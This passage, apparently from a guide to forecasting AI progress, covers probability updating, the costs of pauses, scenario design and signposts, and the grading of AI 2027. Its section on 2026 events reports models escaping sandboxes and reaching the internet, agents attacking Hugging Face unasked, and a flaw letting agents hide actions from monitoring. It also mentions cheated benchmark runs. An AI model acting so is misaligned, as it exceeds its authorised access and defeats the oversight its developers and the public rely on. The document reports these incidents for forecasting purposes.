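Suppose every path is either fast, with a speed-up of 1.7, or slow, with a speed-up of 1.2, and that the fast paths started with a probability of 4%. If METR's result was ten times as likely under the fast paths, their probability rises to 29% (0.4 / 1.36). If it was only three times as likely, their probability rises to 11%. A filter that discards the slow paths sets it to 100% in both cases. For the fast paths to reach 50%, METR's result would have to be 24 times as likely under them. The result is unlikely to be such strong evidence, because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on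 the method.

However, the 4% came from a model that may have been wrong. When a result is this improbable under a model, a forecaster should trust the model's original probabilities less, which makes the slow paths less certain too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the faulty assumption but reached no strong conclusion. Until someone finds it, forecasters shouldn't adopt the February date as their own median, because it shows only what the old model implies if 1.7 is correct.

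The surviving paths also imply that AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. If so, it should be about as good as one at picking promising experiments. Anthropic could test this by having models and researchers rank the same proposals, running all the proposed experiments regardless of rank, and comparing the rankings with the results.

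## Adding laws, pauses and other outside events

Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Less than three weeks after they published this forecast, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anyone using the forecast now has to judge whether a six-week delay is substantial and how likely a longer one is.

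### Trend, event or assumption

Forecasters can treat an outside influence as a slow trend, as an event with a probability, or as an assumption. A trend suits influences that build up gradually. For example, if local opposition each year adds a month to the average construction time of a data centre, the forecaster can slightly lower the growth rate of compute.

A forecaster who adds an event to a scenario needs to give it a probability, a date and an estimated effect. Sometimes the date is known years ahead. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allowed the European Commission to start enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. A forecaster in December 2024 could be fairly sure of that date but had to guess how the Commission would use its powers.

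Many forecasters assume that outside influences such as laws stay fixed, because politics is harder to model than chips. The Government Office for Science leaves out any intervention by the British government but includes other policy. Cooperation between nations is one of its six uncertainties, and in one of its five futures international standards keep AI systems mostly secure.

A conditional forecast isn't a prediction that its condition will hold. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no slowdown, but readers can't infer that they expect none, since they call for an industry-wide pause. The forecast also doesn't mean that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, because that depends partly on how likely a slowdown is. Similarly, the British report warns that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm "without government intervention", which isn't a prediction that governments will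 fail to act.

The condition in a conditional forecast also needs a threshold. Without one, a forecaster could blame almost any delay if SAR hasn't arrived by the end of 2027. The forecaster can prevent this by defining a substantial slowdown in advance, for instance as at least 90 days in one year without frontier training at the leading company.

### From a conditional to an unconditional forecast

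To remove the condition, a forecaster needs the chance that it holds and a second forecast for the case where it doesn't. Suppose there is a 70% chance of no slowdown, and the chance of reaching a milestone is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one. Then

P(milestone) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

With these numbers, each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of a slowdown lowers the result by five points. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The same invented slowdown figures lower that range to about 28% to 49%.

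Mowshowitz puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and presents this as a disagreement with Lifland and colleagues. However, someone who shared their view of the technology, and so gave 60% if nothing slowed development, could also arrive at 45% by adding a 30% chance of a slowdown. Unless forecasters publish both their estimate without a slowdown and their probability of one, readers can't tell whether they disagree about AI or about politics.

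The calculation leaves out a link between the speed of progress and the chance of a slowdown. Fast progress makes a slowdown more likely because it brings more accidents and alarm. The table assumes that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and its invented numbers average to the same 30%, 60% and 10% as before.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slowdown | 45% | 15% | 30% |
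| Milestone without a slowdown | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Milestone with a slowdown | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Milestone overall | 56% | 26% | 41% |

The overall chance falls from 45% to 41% because slowdowns tend to happen in the cases where AI would otherwise have reached the milestone.

### The events of 2026

Outside events can change what AI systems are able to do, which systems customers get, or neither. The table classifies the main events of 2026 as of early December.

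| Event | What it changed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | Capability, by up to 25 days in total |
| OpenAI shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Release |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Neither yet; capability from 2027 |
| US export controls on chips | Capability of Chinese developers, but not the world record |
| Texas's pause on grid approvals for data centres | Neither yet; compute from about 2028 |
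| White House accord | Neither yet |
| EU enforcement powers | Release in the EU, if the Commission uses them |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. For two weeks, the company stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

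The second pause was shorter but broader. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. Researchers had therefore been without their best AI assistants, as well as their training runs, for 11 days.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because, it said, the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had already built the model, so the decision changed only what customers could use. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later. A forecaster who counted only public models in the meantime would have missed one that OpenAI already had.

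Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the decision.

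Outsiders can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company still released new models on 9 November. However, Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in October, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so there probably was some delay. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would use its chips for later training stages during the pause. If so, the pause would cause a delay of less than six weeks.

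In September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of this limits training, although an auditor's findings could lead a company to postpone a release.

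The EU's powers are stronger because the Commission can fine a developer and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The developer could comply by keeping the model out of Europe and still train its successor elsewhere. Such an order would therefore have little effect on a scenario about the best agent in the world, though it would matter greatly in one about European companies' use of AI.

Texas's pause on grid approvals affects sites that developers haven't built yet. Since a data centre takes at least a year to build, any loss of compute would start in about 2028. Developers can also build in other states or generate their own power. A forecaster who has already included a delay for scarce power shouldn't add another for Texas.

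*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for the United States to keep its export controls on chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names three bills that Amodei supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Tighter controls could also indirectly slow the development of the best American models, because a larger lead over China would make it less risky for American companies to pause.

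Statements of intent should change a forecast's probability of a slowdown, not its capability trend. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span on 12 September. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition. By early December, the only slowdowns were ones that individual companies had chosen, and each lasted weeks rather than months.

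### How much capability a pause costs

If progress stops completely for a time L and then continues at its old rate, capability relative to the trend is

2^(−L/d)

where d is the doubling time. The table uses a doubling time of four months and the 16-hour agent of December 2026, whose successors would otherwise reach 1,024 hours in December 2028. The middle column assumes that half of the usual progress continues because researchers keep improving algorithms while training stops.

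| Length of pause | Capability if all progress stops | Capability if half continues | Horizon in December 2028 if all progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 94% of trend | 97% | 960 hours |
| 2 weeks | 92% | 96% | 950 hours |
| 6 weeks | 79% | 89% | 810 hours |
| 6 months | 35% | 59% | 360 hours |

Losing two weeks of progress leaves capability about 8% below trend, far too little to detect with confidence intervals as wide as METR's. Even a six-week loss would be hard to see in the data, so an unbroken trend line isn't proof that a company never paused.

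The loss can be smaller than in the table because data centres keep opening during a pause. If chips were the main limit, the first training run afterwards can be larger than it would have been without the pause, and the company makes up some of the lost time. The loss can also be larger than in the table if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In that case, losing six weeks at any point leaves capability 42% below trend in December 2028, compared with 21% if the doubling time stays constant.

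When only one company pauses, its rivals limit the effect on the world's best model:

delay to the record = the shorter of the pause and the leader's head start

If the leader stops for six months and its closest rival is two months behind, the rival matches the old record after two months and keeps improving, so later records come only two months late. According to Amodei, the gap between leading American companies seldom exceeds a few months, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. By the same reasoning, even a two-year pause across the whole American industry would delay the record by no more than a year if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

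Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. It wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a rule weakens the feedback loop because researchers have to work with older AI during the wait.

A rough estimate can start from the previous section's figures, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI and a doubling of that gain every 3.3 months. Anthropic's current rule, which would keep assistants 14 days older, would lower the speed-up to about 1.64, a difference that hardly matters for a forecast. The proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days would lower it to about 1.4 to 1.5, removing between a third and nearly half of the gain from AI. These estimates assume that companies would otherwise use each model immediately and that they don't reclassify capability research as safety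 work, which the rule exempts.

Frequent short pauses are easier to treat as a trend. OpenAI's two pauses covered at most 25 of the 122 days from August to November, about a fifth. If a company lost a fifth of its time to pauses over the next two years, a four-month doubling time would become five months, and the horizon in December 2028 would be about 450 hours. This is a pessimistic case because the August pause stopped only part of OpenAI's training and both pauses followed a cluster of incidents.

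### Rare events and accidents

A rare event can be too unlikely to include in a central scenario but too important to ignore. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a war cuts off chip exports from Taiwan and stops progress for a year. The average delay is then 0.6 months, but the actual delay would be either zero or a year. It makes more sense to leave the central forecast unchanged and describe the war in a separate branch.

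The chance that at least one unlikely event will happen also rises with the number of such events. If ten independent events each have a 3% chance of happening within two years, there is a 26% chance that at least one will. A writer who leaves out all ten because each is improbable is assuming that none will happen, which has only a 74% chance.

Accidents caused by AI are harder to place in a scenario because some of their effects work against each other. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), two developments changed the mind of Amodei, who heads OpenAI's main competitor, about the pace of AI: this attack and the fact that AI had begun to help build its successors. In September, Amodei called for slower capability gains across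 the industry in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

The incidents also increased work on security. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out. The models found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed those flaws before it resumed training. Such work takes people and chips away from making models more capable, but it can prevent a worse accident or shorten the next pause.

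More incidents are still likely. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and the safety group Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

A scenario can include both the pause and the diversion of effort. For example, a serious accident in June 2027 might stop progress everywhere for two months, after which companies move enough people and chips to security to slow progress by 10%. By December 2028, the pause has delayed progress by two months and the diversion by another 1.6 (10% of the remaining 16 months). If the trend doubles every four months, a 3.6-month delay leaves capability at about 54% of trend, or a horizon of roughly 550 hours.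 If the extra security prevents a second two-month pause in 2028, it prevents slightly more delay than the 1.6 months it causes.

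## Writing a set of scenarios and giving them probabilities

A serious accident is one of many events that could change what agents can do by December 2028. If a forecaster considers ten such events, and each either happens or doesn't, there are 1,024 possible futures. That is too many to read, so scenario writers need a way to pick a few that differ in ways their readers care about.

### From a list of factors to a few stories

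Most projects follow roughly these steps:

1. List the factors that could shape the future.
2. Rank them by importance and uncertainty.
3. Choose a few that rank high on both, the critical uncertainties.
4. Combine their possible values.
5. Discard combinations that contradict themselves.
6. Write stories for some or all of the combinations that remain.
7. Name signposts, which are observable events that would show which scenario is unfolding.

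The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, used this approach for a report on AI agents. The report came out in early January 2026, according to techUK's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI* (2026). The ICO's *Annex I* describes two workshops in which participants played the parts of interested groups and invented events that might affect AI agents. After further research and interviews, the ICO listed more than two dozen variables, from agents' reliability to public trust in them.

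Chip supply in early 2027 is important but fairly certain because companies have already ordered most of the chips, so every scenario can use the same figure. The ICO also ranked its variables by relevance to its own work, which left three candidates: agent capability, agent adoption and market diversity.

The chosen factors should be as independent as possible, or some combinations will hardly ever occur. The ICO drafted four scenarios for each pair of its three candidate factors, compared what it learned from each set, and chose capability and adoption. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and removed those that were mainly causes or effects of others. For example, it dropped job losses because they depend largely on how much AI systems can do on their own.

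The 2023 edition of the Government Office for Science's scenarios used five uncertainties with two extreme values each, which gave 32 combinations. The office discarded 19 of these as implausible or incoherent, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

Precise definitions make contradictions easier to find. One of the Centre for Future Generations' factors is whether a single developer leads all others by at least a year. Another is whether the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. If the leader is American, both can't be true. The centre also excluded worlds with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse because misuse mattered more for policy, though it didn't consider those worlds unlikely. But its published code for this exclusion describes the opposite case, in which guardrails against misuse fail. Someone should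 recheck such rules before anyone starts writing the scenarios.

The ICO answered the same 12 questions in each scenario's story, including what the public uses agents for and what complaints the regulator receives. This keeps the scenarios comparable by preventing a writer from discussing jobs in one and privacy in another.

### Four designs compared

The four sets below differ in how many factors they vary and how far ahead they look.

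| Set | What varies | Futures | Horizon | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Capability and adoption | 4 | 2 to 5 years | None |
| Government Office for Science | Six critical uncertainties | 5 | 2030 | None |
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no factors | 5, with 10 endings | 2029, in some cases 2032 | None |
| appliedAI Institute | Speed of technical progress | 3 | 36 months, to 2029 | 5%, 50%, 45% |

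The two-variable grid is the easiest to remember. The ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI* gives these names to its four cells:

| | Low capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| High adoption | Just good enough to be everywhere | Ubiquitous agents |
| Low adoption | Scarce, simple agents | Agents in waiting |

The grid helped the ICO see that the type of harm would change as well as the amount. If weak agents spread widely, many people will complain about mistakes, such as an agent sharing the wrong personal data. If strong agents spread widely, much of the harm will come from agents that work as intended, such as those that gather information about someone from many sources.

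The grid's simplicity has drawbacks. The ICO's "capability" combines autonomy, reliability and several other traits, which the regulator acknowledges may not improve together. In OpenAI's data on real work, for example, the 50% time horizon appears to have grown much faster than the 80% one. Even the high-capability scenarios exclude AI that radically speeds up AI research, so the grid leaves out the feedback loop that causes much of the disagreement about 2028. The grid also treats capability and adoption as independent, but they may be linked. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, which would make "Agents in waiting" less likely than its equal share of the grid suggests.

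With more factors, a writer can show that the same technology leads to different outcomes. The Government Office for Science scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 for capability, but in "Open Frontier" freely available models are much closer to the best ones, and the security score is 2, compared with 4 in "Slow Burn". A department that prepares for disruption only if AI progress is fast would be unprepared for "Open Frontier".

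The five scenarios cover very few of the possible combinations of six uncertainties. Rating each uncertainty on a five-point scale gives 15,625 combinations, and using only the two ends of each scale still gives 64. The scenarios' dates also make them hard to use for a two-year forecast. Progress slows after 2028 in both slow scenarios, and the main advances in capability arrive from 2029 in two of the others. A forecaster whose period ends in December 2028 can use the same method but has to write new scenarios that diverge earlier.

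The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* includes scenarios that fork. Its "Plateau" scenario leads to a training run in 2027 with five times more compute than any public model has used. In one ending, the result disappoints and investors leave. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly, and hackers use altered copies. The fork shows policymakers which event to watch. However, a single probability for "Plateau" would be hard to interpret, because the scenario includes a future with a large jump in capability.

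The centre's yes-or-no factors are precise but hide differences of degree. The centre counts AI research as automated if AI can make the whole process at least three times as fast, so a speed-up of 2.9 times would count as "no", the same as no speed-up. Yet forecasters changed their dates because of METR's estimate of a speed-up of only about 1.7 times.

Even ten endings can share a doubtful assumption. The centre assumed that training compute would at first grow between 2.5-fold a year in "Plateau" and 3.5-fold in "Takeoff", and that growth would then slow. All of these rates are below the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured. A forecaster can find such gaps by comparing the range of each important number across the scenarios with its range in the evidence.

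The appliedAI Institute varies only the speed of technical progress and calls its three futures "projections" because they leave out how society responds. Its web page describes them as mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, meaning exactly one should fit. Scenarios need this property for their probabilities to add up to 100%. The Government Office for Science deliberately wrote scenarios without it, because the real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another.

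### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

People who want probabilities argue that without them nobody can score a set of scenarios or use it to set priorities. Suppose a government can spend €1 million on a measure that saves €5 million if AI progress accelerates and nothing otherwise. The measure is worthwhile on average if the chance of acceleration is above 20%. If the scenarios have no probabilities, officials will guess whether the chance is that high, perhaps without noticing that they are guessing.

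Opponents reply that assigning probabilities implies knowledge that nobody has. The Government Office for Science distinguishes risk from uncertainty, which it says "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it. If one scenario is given the highest probability, readers may plan only for that one.

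The Government Office for Science's claim is too strong for a two-year horizon, because chip orders, monthly success rates and assessments like METR's reduce uncertainty about 2028, even if they can't remove it. But Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a Taiwan crisis without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than planning around a single estimate, and warn against choosing futures because they seem comfortable and probable.

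They also see a practical reason why officials ignore forecasts. Officials can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a policy would change that chance. A more useful forecast would give two probabilities, for example 20% under current policy and 12% if the government requires a 90-day wait before companies use a new model for AI research. The second figure is harder to estimate, but it is directly relevant to deciding whether to require the wait.

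The appliedAI Institute lists 33 policy measures on its web page. It recommends 20 under every projection, 8 if progress continues or accelerates (95% probability) and 5 only if it accelerates (45%). The grouping depends on which projections a measure suits, so it would be the same if acceleration had a probability of 30%. The 45% is useful when a government compares a measure's cost with its benefit. In the €1 million example, the decision would be the same at any probability above 20%, so a rough estimate is often enough.

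In principle, anyone can also score the institute's forecast by adding up the squared errors for the three projections:

- If progress continues at its recent pace: 0.05² + (0.50 − 1)² + 0.45² = 0.455
- If it accelerates: 0.05² + 0.50² + (0.45 − 1)² = 0.555

Somebody who gave each projection a probability of one third would score 0.667 in either case, so the institute would do better. It would be hard to decide which projection came true, though. The institute describes one as "steady capability gains" and the other as "compounding gains", but steady exponential growth also compounds, and the institute gives no overall threshold between them. Without a rule for deciding which came true, the probabilities can't be scored.

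Adding probabilities to an existing set of contrasting scenarios doesn't work well either. If the 13 combinations that remained in the 2023 British exercise had been equally likely, the probabilities of the five chosen ones would have totaled only 38%. A forecaster who wants probabilities should first divide all possible outcomes into a few clearly defined groups, give each group a probability, and then write one example scenario for each.

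### Why detail makes a story less likely

A chain of likely steps can make an unlikely story, as the earlier ten-step example showed. With six independent steps at 80% each, the chance that all of them happen is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

Readers tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than another group gave to the break alone. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

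Defenders of detailed stories answer that the steps aren't independent. Ample funding, for example, makes it more likely that data centres open on time, that companies hire more researchers and that experiments get enough chips. Suppose there is a 75% chance of ample funding, in which case each step has a 95% chance. For each step to have an 80% chance overall, its chance without ample funding must be 35%. If nothing else links the steps, the chance of the whole story is

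0.75 × 0.95⁶ + 0.25 × 0.35⁶ ≈ 0.55

or about twice as high. It could never exceed 80%, because the whole story can't be more likely than any one step.

This defence works only if 80% is each step's chance on its own. Writers often mean that each step has an 80% chance *given that the previous steps happened*. Those figures already account for the correlation between steps, so the chance of all the steps happening is 26% however correlated they are, and raising it would count the correlation twice.

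The better argument for detail is that it exposes mistakes. In the "Plateau" scenario, progress stalls because developers run out of good text, agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, and investors stop paying for large data centres. The scenario describes an "investment drought" and a further slowdown in capability by late 2026. In reality, capital spending on AI and the record ECI score were both still rising quickly, so a reader can reject this route to a plateau. If the centre had written only that progress might slow down, readers would have had nothing to check yet.

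Rejecting one route to a slowdown doesn't rule out a slowdown, because progress could slow for another reason, such as a long pause in training. This is another reason to assign the probability to the group of outcomes and treat the story as one example from it.

### Choosing signposts

A signpost is useful if it is much more likely in one scenario than in the others. Financial markets fall in 2028 in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", so such a fall would fit slow progress but wouldn't show which of the two scenarios was unfolding. In "Open Frontier", the fall happens because businesses switch to cheaper open models. The share of business AI use that goes to open models would therefore be a better signpost, and it might change before the market does.

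Signposts need the same precision as forecast questions. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. To use the second signpost, planners first need to decide whether "half" refers to hours of work, number of tasks or value.

The appliedAI Institute has a good procedure for using signposts. When one occurs, the institute aims to review the evidence within two weeks, and it publishes an explanation if a probability changes by more than five percentage points. Some of its signposts are less reliable, such as a METR time horizon above 24 hours, which would shift probability towards acceleration. The institute doesn't specify how to count runs in which a model cheated, so two analysts could disagree about whether GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed 24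 hours.

Another of its signposts is met when several companies report that AI writes most of their code. According to the institute's study, leading firms had already reported this, so the signpost could provide little new information. Someone also has to update the readings. In August 2026 the institute's page still listed a score by Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as the latest result on its main coding test.

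### An illustrative set for December 2028

The following scenarios are illustrative, and their probabilities are invented. They cover the two years from December 2026 and differ in whether AI's contribution to AI research keeps growing and whether compute keeps growing at close to its recent pace. A funding crisis, a chip shortage or a long pause could slow compute growth.

| | Compute keeps growing | Compute falls short |
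|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution keeps growing | 35% | 10% |
| AI's contribution levels off | 35% | 20% |

The factors aren't independent. There is a 50% chance that AI's contribution keeps growing if compute does (35 out of 70), but only a 33% chance if compute falls short (10 out of 30), because researchers need chips to test the agents' ideas. A fuller version could use the cross-impact methods described earlier.

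The two mixed cases would probably lead to a similar pace of progress, so the set combines them. For simplicity, it also assumes that each case always leads to the outcome shown here:

| Scenario | Rise in the record ECI score, December 2026 to December 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Less than 20 points | 20% |
| Steady progress | 20 to 40 points | 45% |
| Acceleration | More than 40 points | 35% |

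The recent trend of 14 points a year would add 28 points in two years, near the middle of the range for steady progress. At five points per doubling, a rise of 20 points would raise the 16-hour agent's time horizon to about 256 hours, and a rise of 40 points would raise it to about 4,100 hours. Both scores should come from the same edition of Epoch AI's index, so that a revision doesn't change the result. If Epoch AI stops publishing the index, the forecast is void.

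**Slowdown.** In spring 2027 a large cloud company's AI revenue disappoints, and lenders demand higher interest from the whole industry. Several data centres open late or not at all. Developers use more of their chips to serve paying customers and fewer for experiments. Agents become cheaper and more reliable, but in December 2028 the best one still struggles with projects that take a person more than a few weeks.

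In the **steady progress** scenario, agents write the code for most experiments in 2027, but people still choose which ones to run because AI is slow to improve at judging which are worthwhile. Faster coding mainly lengthens the queue for chips. By December 2028, the best agent can often complete a software project of four or five months, and companies still have people check its work at every stage.

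**Acceleration.** In mid-2027 agents complete most day-long research tasks without help. They also become good at predicting which experiments will succeed, so a company gets more research done with the same chips. In early 2028 the company lets agents choose most of its experiments. By December the best agent can often finish software projects that would take a skilled person more than two years.

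Each scenario has two signposts:

| Scenario | Date | Signpost |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | By 31 October 2027 | Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together report lower capital spending for a quarter than a year earlier |
| Slowdown | By 31 March 2028 | The leading developer has gone at least 90 days within one year without frontier training |
| Steady progress | On 31 December 2027 | The record ECI score is 10 to 20 points higher than in December 2026 |
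| Steady progress | By 30 June 2028 | A new outside assessment finds that AI makes overall progress at a leading developer 1.5 to 3 times as fast |
| Acceleration | By 30 June 2027 | OpenAI reports a month in which its agents completed at least 80% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own |
| Acceleration | By 31 December 2027 | An outside assessment finds that AI makes overall progress at a leading developer more than 3 times as fast |

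The second signpost for a slowdown covers a route that its story leaves out. No single signpost proves that a scenario is unfolding, so the forecaster should also estimate how likely each one is in all three scenarios. Suppose the chance that OpenAI reports the 80% rate by June 2027 is 60% in the acceleration scenario, 20% with steady progress and 5% in a slowdown. The overall chance is

0.35 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.31

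and acceleration accounts for 0.21 of this, so its new probability would be 0.21 / 0.31, or 68%. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Scenario | December 2026 | If OpenAI reports the 80% rate | If it reports only lower rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 20% | 3% | 28% |
| Steady progress | 45% | 29% | 52% |
| Acceleration | 35% | 68% | 20% |

Acceleration would still have a one-in-five chance if the rates stayed lower, because agents could improve quickly later in 2027. If OpenAI stopped publishing the figures, the forecaster couldn't use either column, since a company may stop for reasons unrelated to how well its agents work.

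## Grading a scenario afterwards: AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

Signposts are only useful if somebody checks them later. *AI 2027* contains many dated numbers, which its authors publicly graded in February and August 2026. They also revised their own forecasts four times within 20 months of publication.

### What AI 2027 predicted

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the field. In the summary on Astral Codex Ten, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The table lists the main predictions.

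| Scenario date | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents sold as personal assistants, but unreliable; 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified; an AI company worth $500 billion |
| End of 2025 | OpenBrain 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, with revenue of $18 billion a year |
| Early 2026 | AI automates much of coding |
| Mid-2026 | China merges its AI projects; its best models are about six months behind |
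| End of 2026 | Software research 1.9 times as fast thanks to AI; revenue of $55 billion a year; a valuation of $2.5 trillion |
| 2027 | Full automation of coding, then superintelligence within about a year |

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the scenario in *AI 2027* their "best guess" and one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because AI could arrive many decades later than expected but only a few years earlier. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder, was 2030. His model gave December 2028, but he had added time to allow for possible mistakes in it.

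A reader can therefore compare events with the scenario or with its authors' forecasts. Slow progress in 2025 would count against the scenario but could be consistent with Lifland's median forecast.

### The pace multiplier

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a simple way to learn from a scenario. Write a detailed path, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the path to match. The adjustment uses the pace multiplier:

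pace multiplier = speed of real progress / speed the scenario predicted

A value of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. For example, AI 2027 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so

(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

When a milestone arrives late, a forecaster can calculate the pace of progress relative to the prediction by dividing the predicted wait by the actual wait. AI 2027 predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion two months after the scenario's publication. It took six months, until October 2025, so the pace was about 0.33 times the predicted one.

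At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, 24 months of its events take about 37 real months (24 / 0.65). In AI 2027, full coding automation comes around the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence comes 12 months later. Dividing the times since publication by 0.65 moves these to December 2027 and mid-2029, which widens the gap between them from 12 months to 18.

This assumes a constant pace. The project expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, and with that adjustment its model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030 for the same two events.

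### The grades

In February 2026 the project put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) added a note in July that newer data suggested about 75%. The August update used 75% as its central figure and gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics are used and how they are averaged. Across that range, the Automated Coder would arrive between March and October 2027.

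The February grades varied widely between metrics:

| Metric | AI 2027 | Reality | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| 80% time horizon | On course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Close to the intended curve | 1.04, or 0.66 against the published graph |
| Revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion a year | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Well behind |
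| Uplift in software research | Rising to 1.9 by the end of 2026 | About as high in late 2025 as the authors had assumed for early 2025 | Far behind |
| Compute | Several predictions | Mostly as predicted, except perhaps the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

The time horizon forecast has two grades because the graph the authors originally shared mistakenly showed a faster rise than a typical run of their model. Measured progress was slightly ahead of the typical run but a third slower than the graph.

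Averaging also changed the result. The project first averaged the grades within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 were about compute. Suppose all seven had a pace of exactly 1. For the overall mean to be 0.75, the other eight must average 0.53. If there are five categories and the other four also average 0.53, the category mean is

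(1 + 4 × 0.53) / 5 ≈ 0.62

The project preferred categories because its main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, rather than how much compute there will be. That reason is sensible, but the choice also lowered the scenario's grade.

### Problems with the grading

The authors are grading their own work, and some of the "real" values are their own estimates. Nobody publishes an official figure for how much AI speeds up software research. The scenario was written before METR's first trial with developers, in which AI slowed them down. AI Futures Project later acknowledged that its starting value for early 2025 had been too high.

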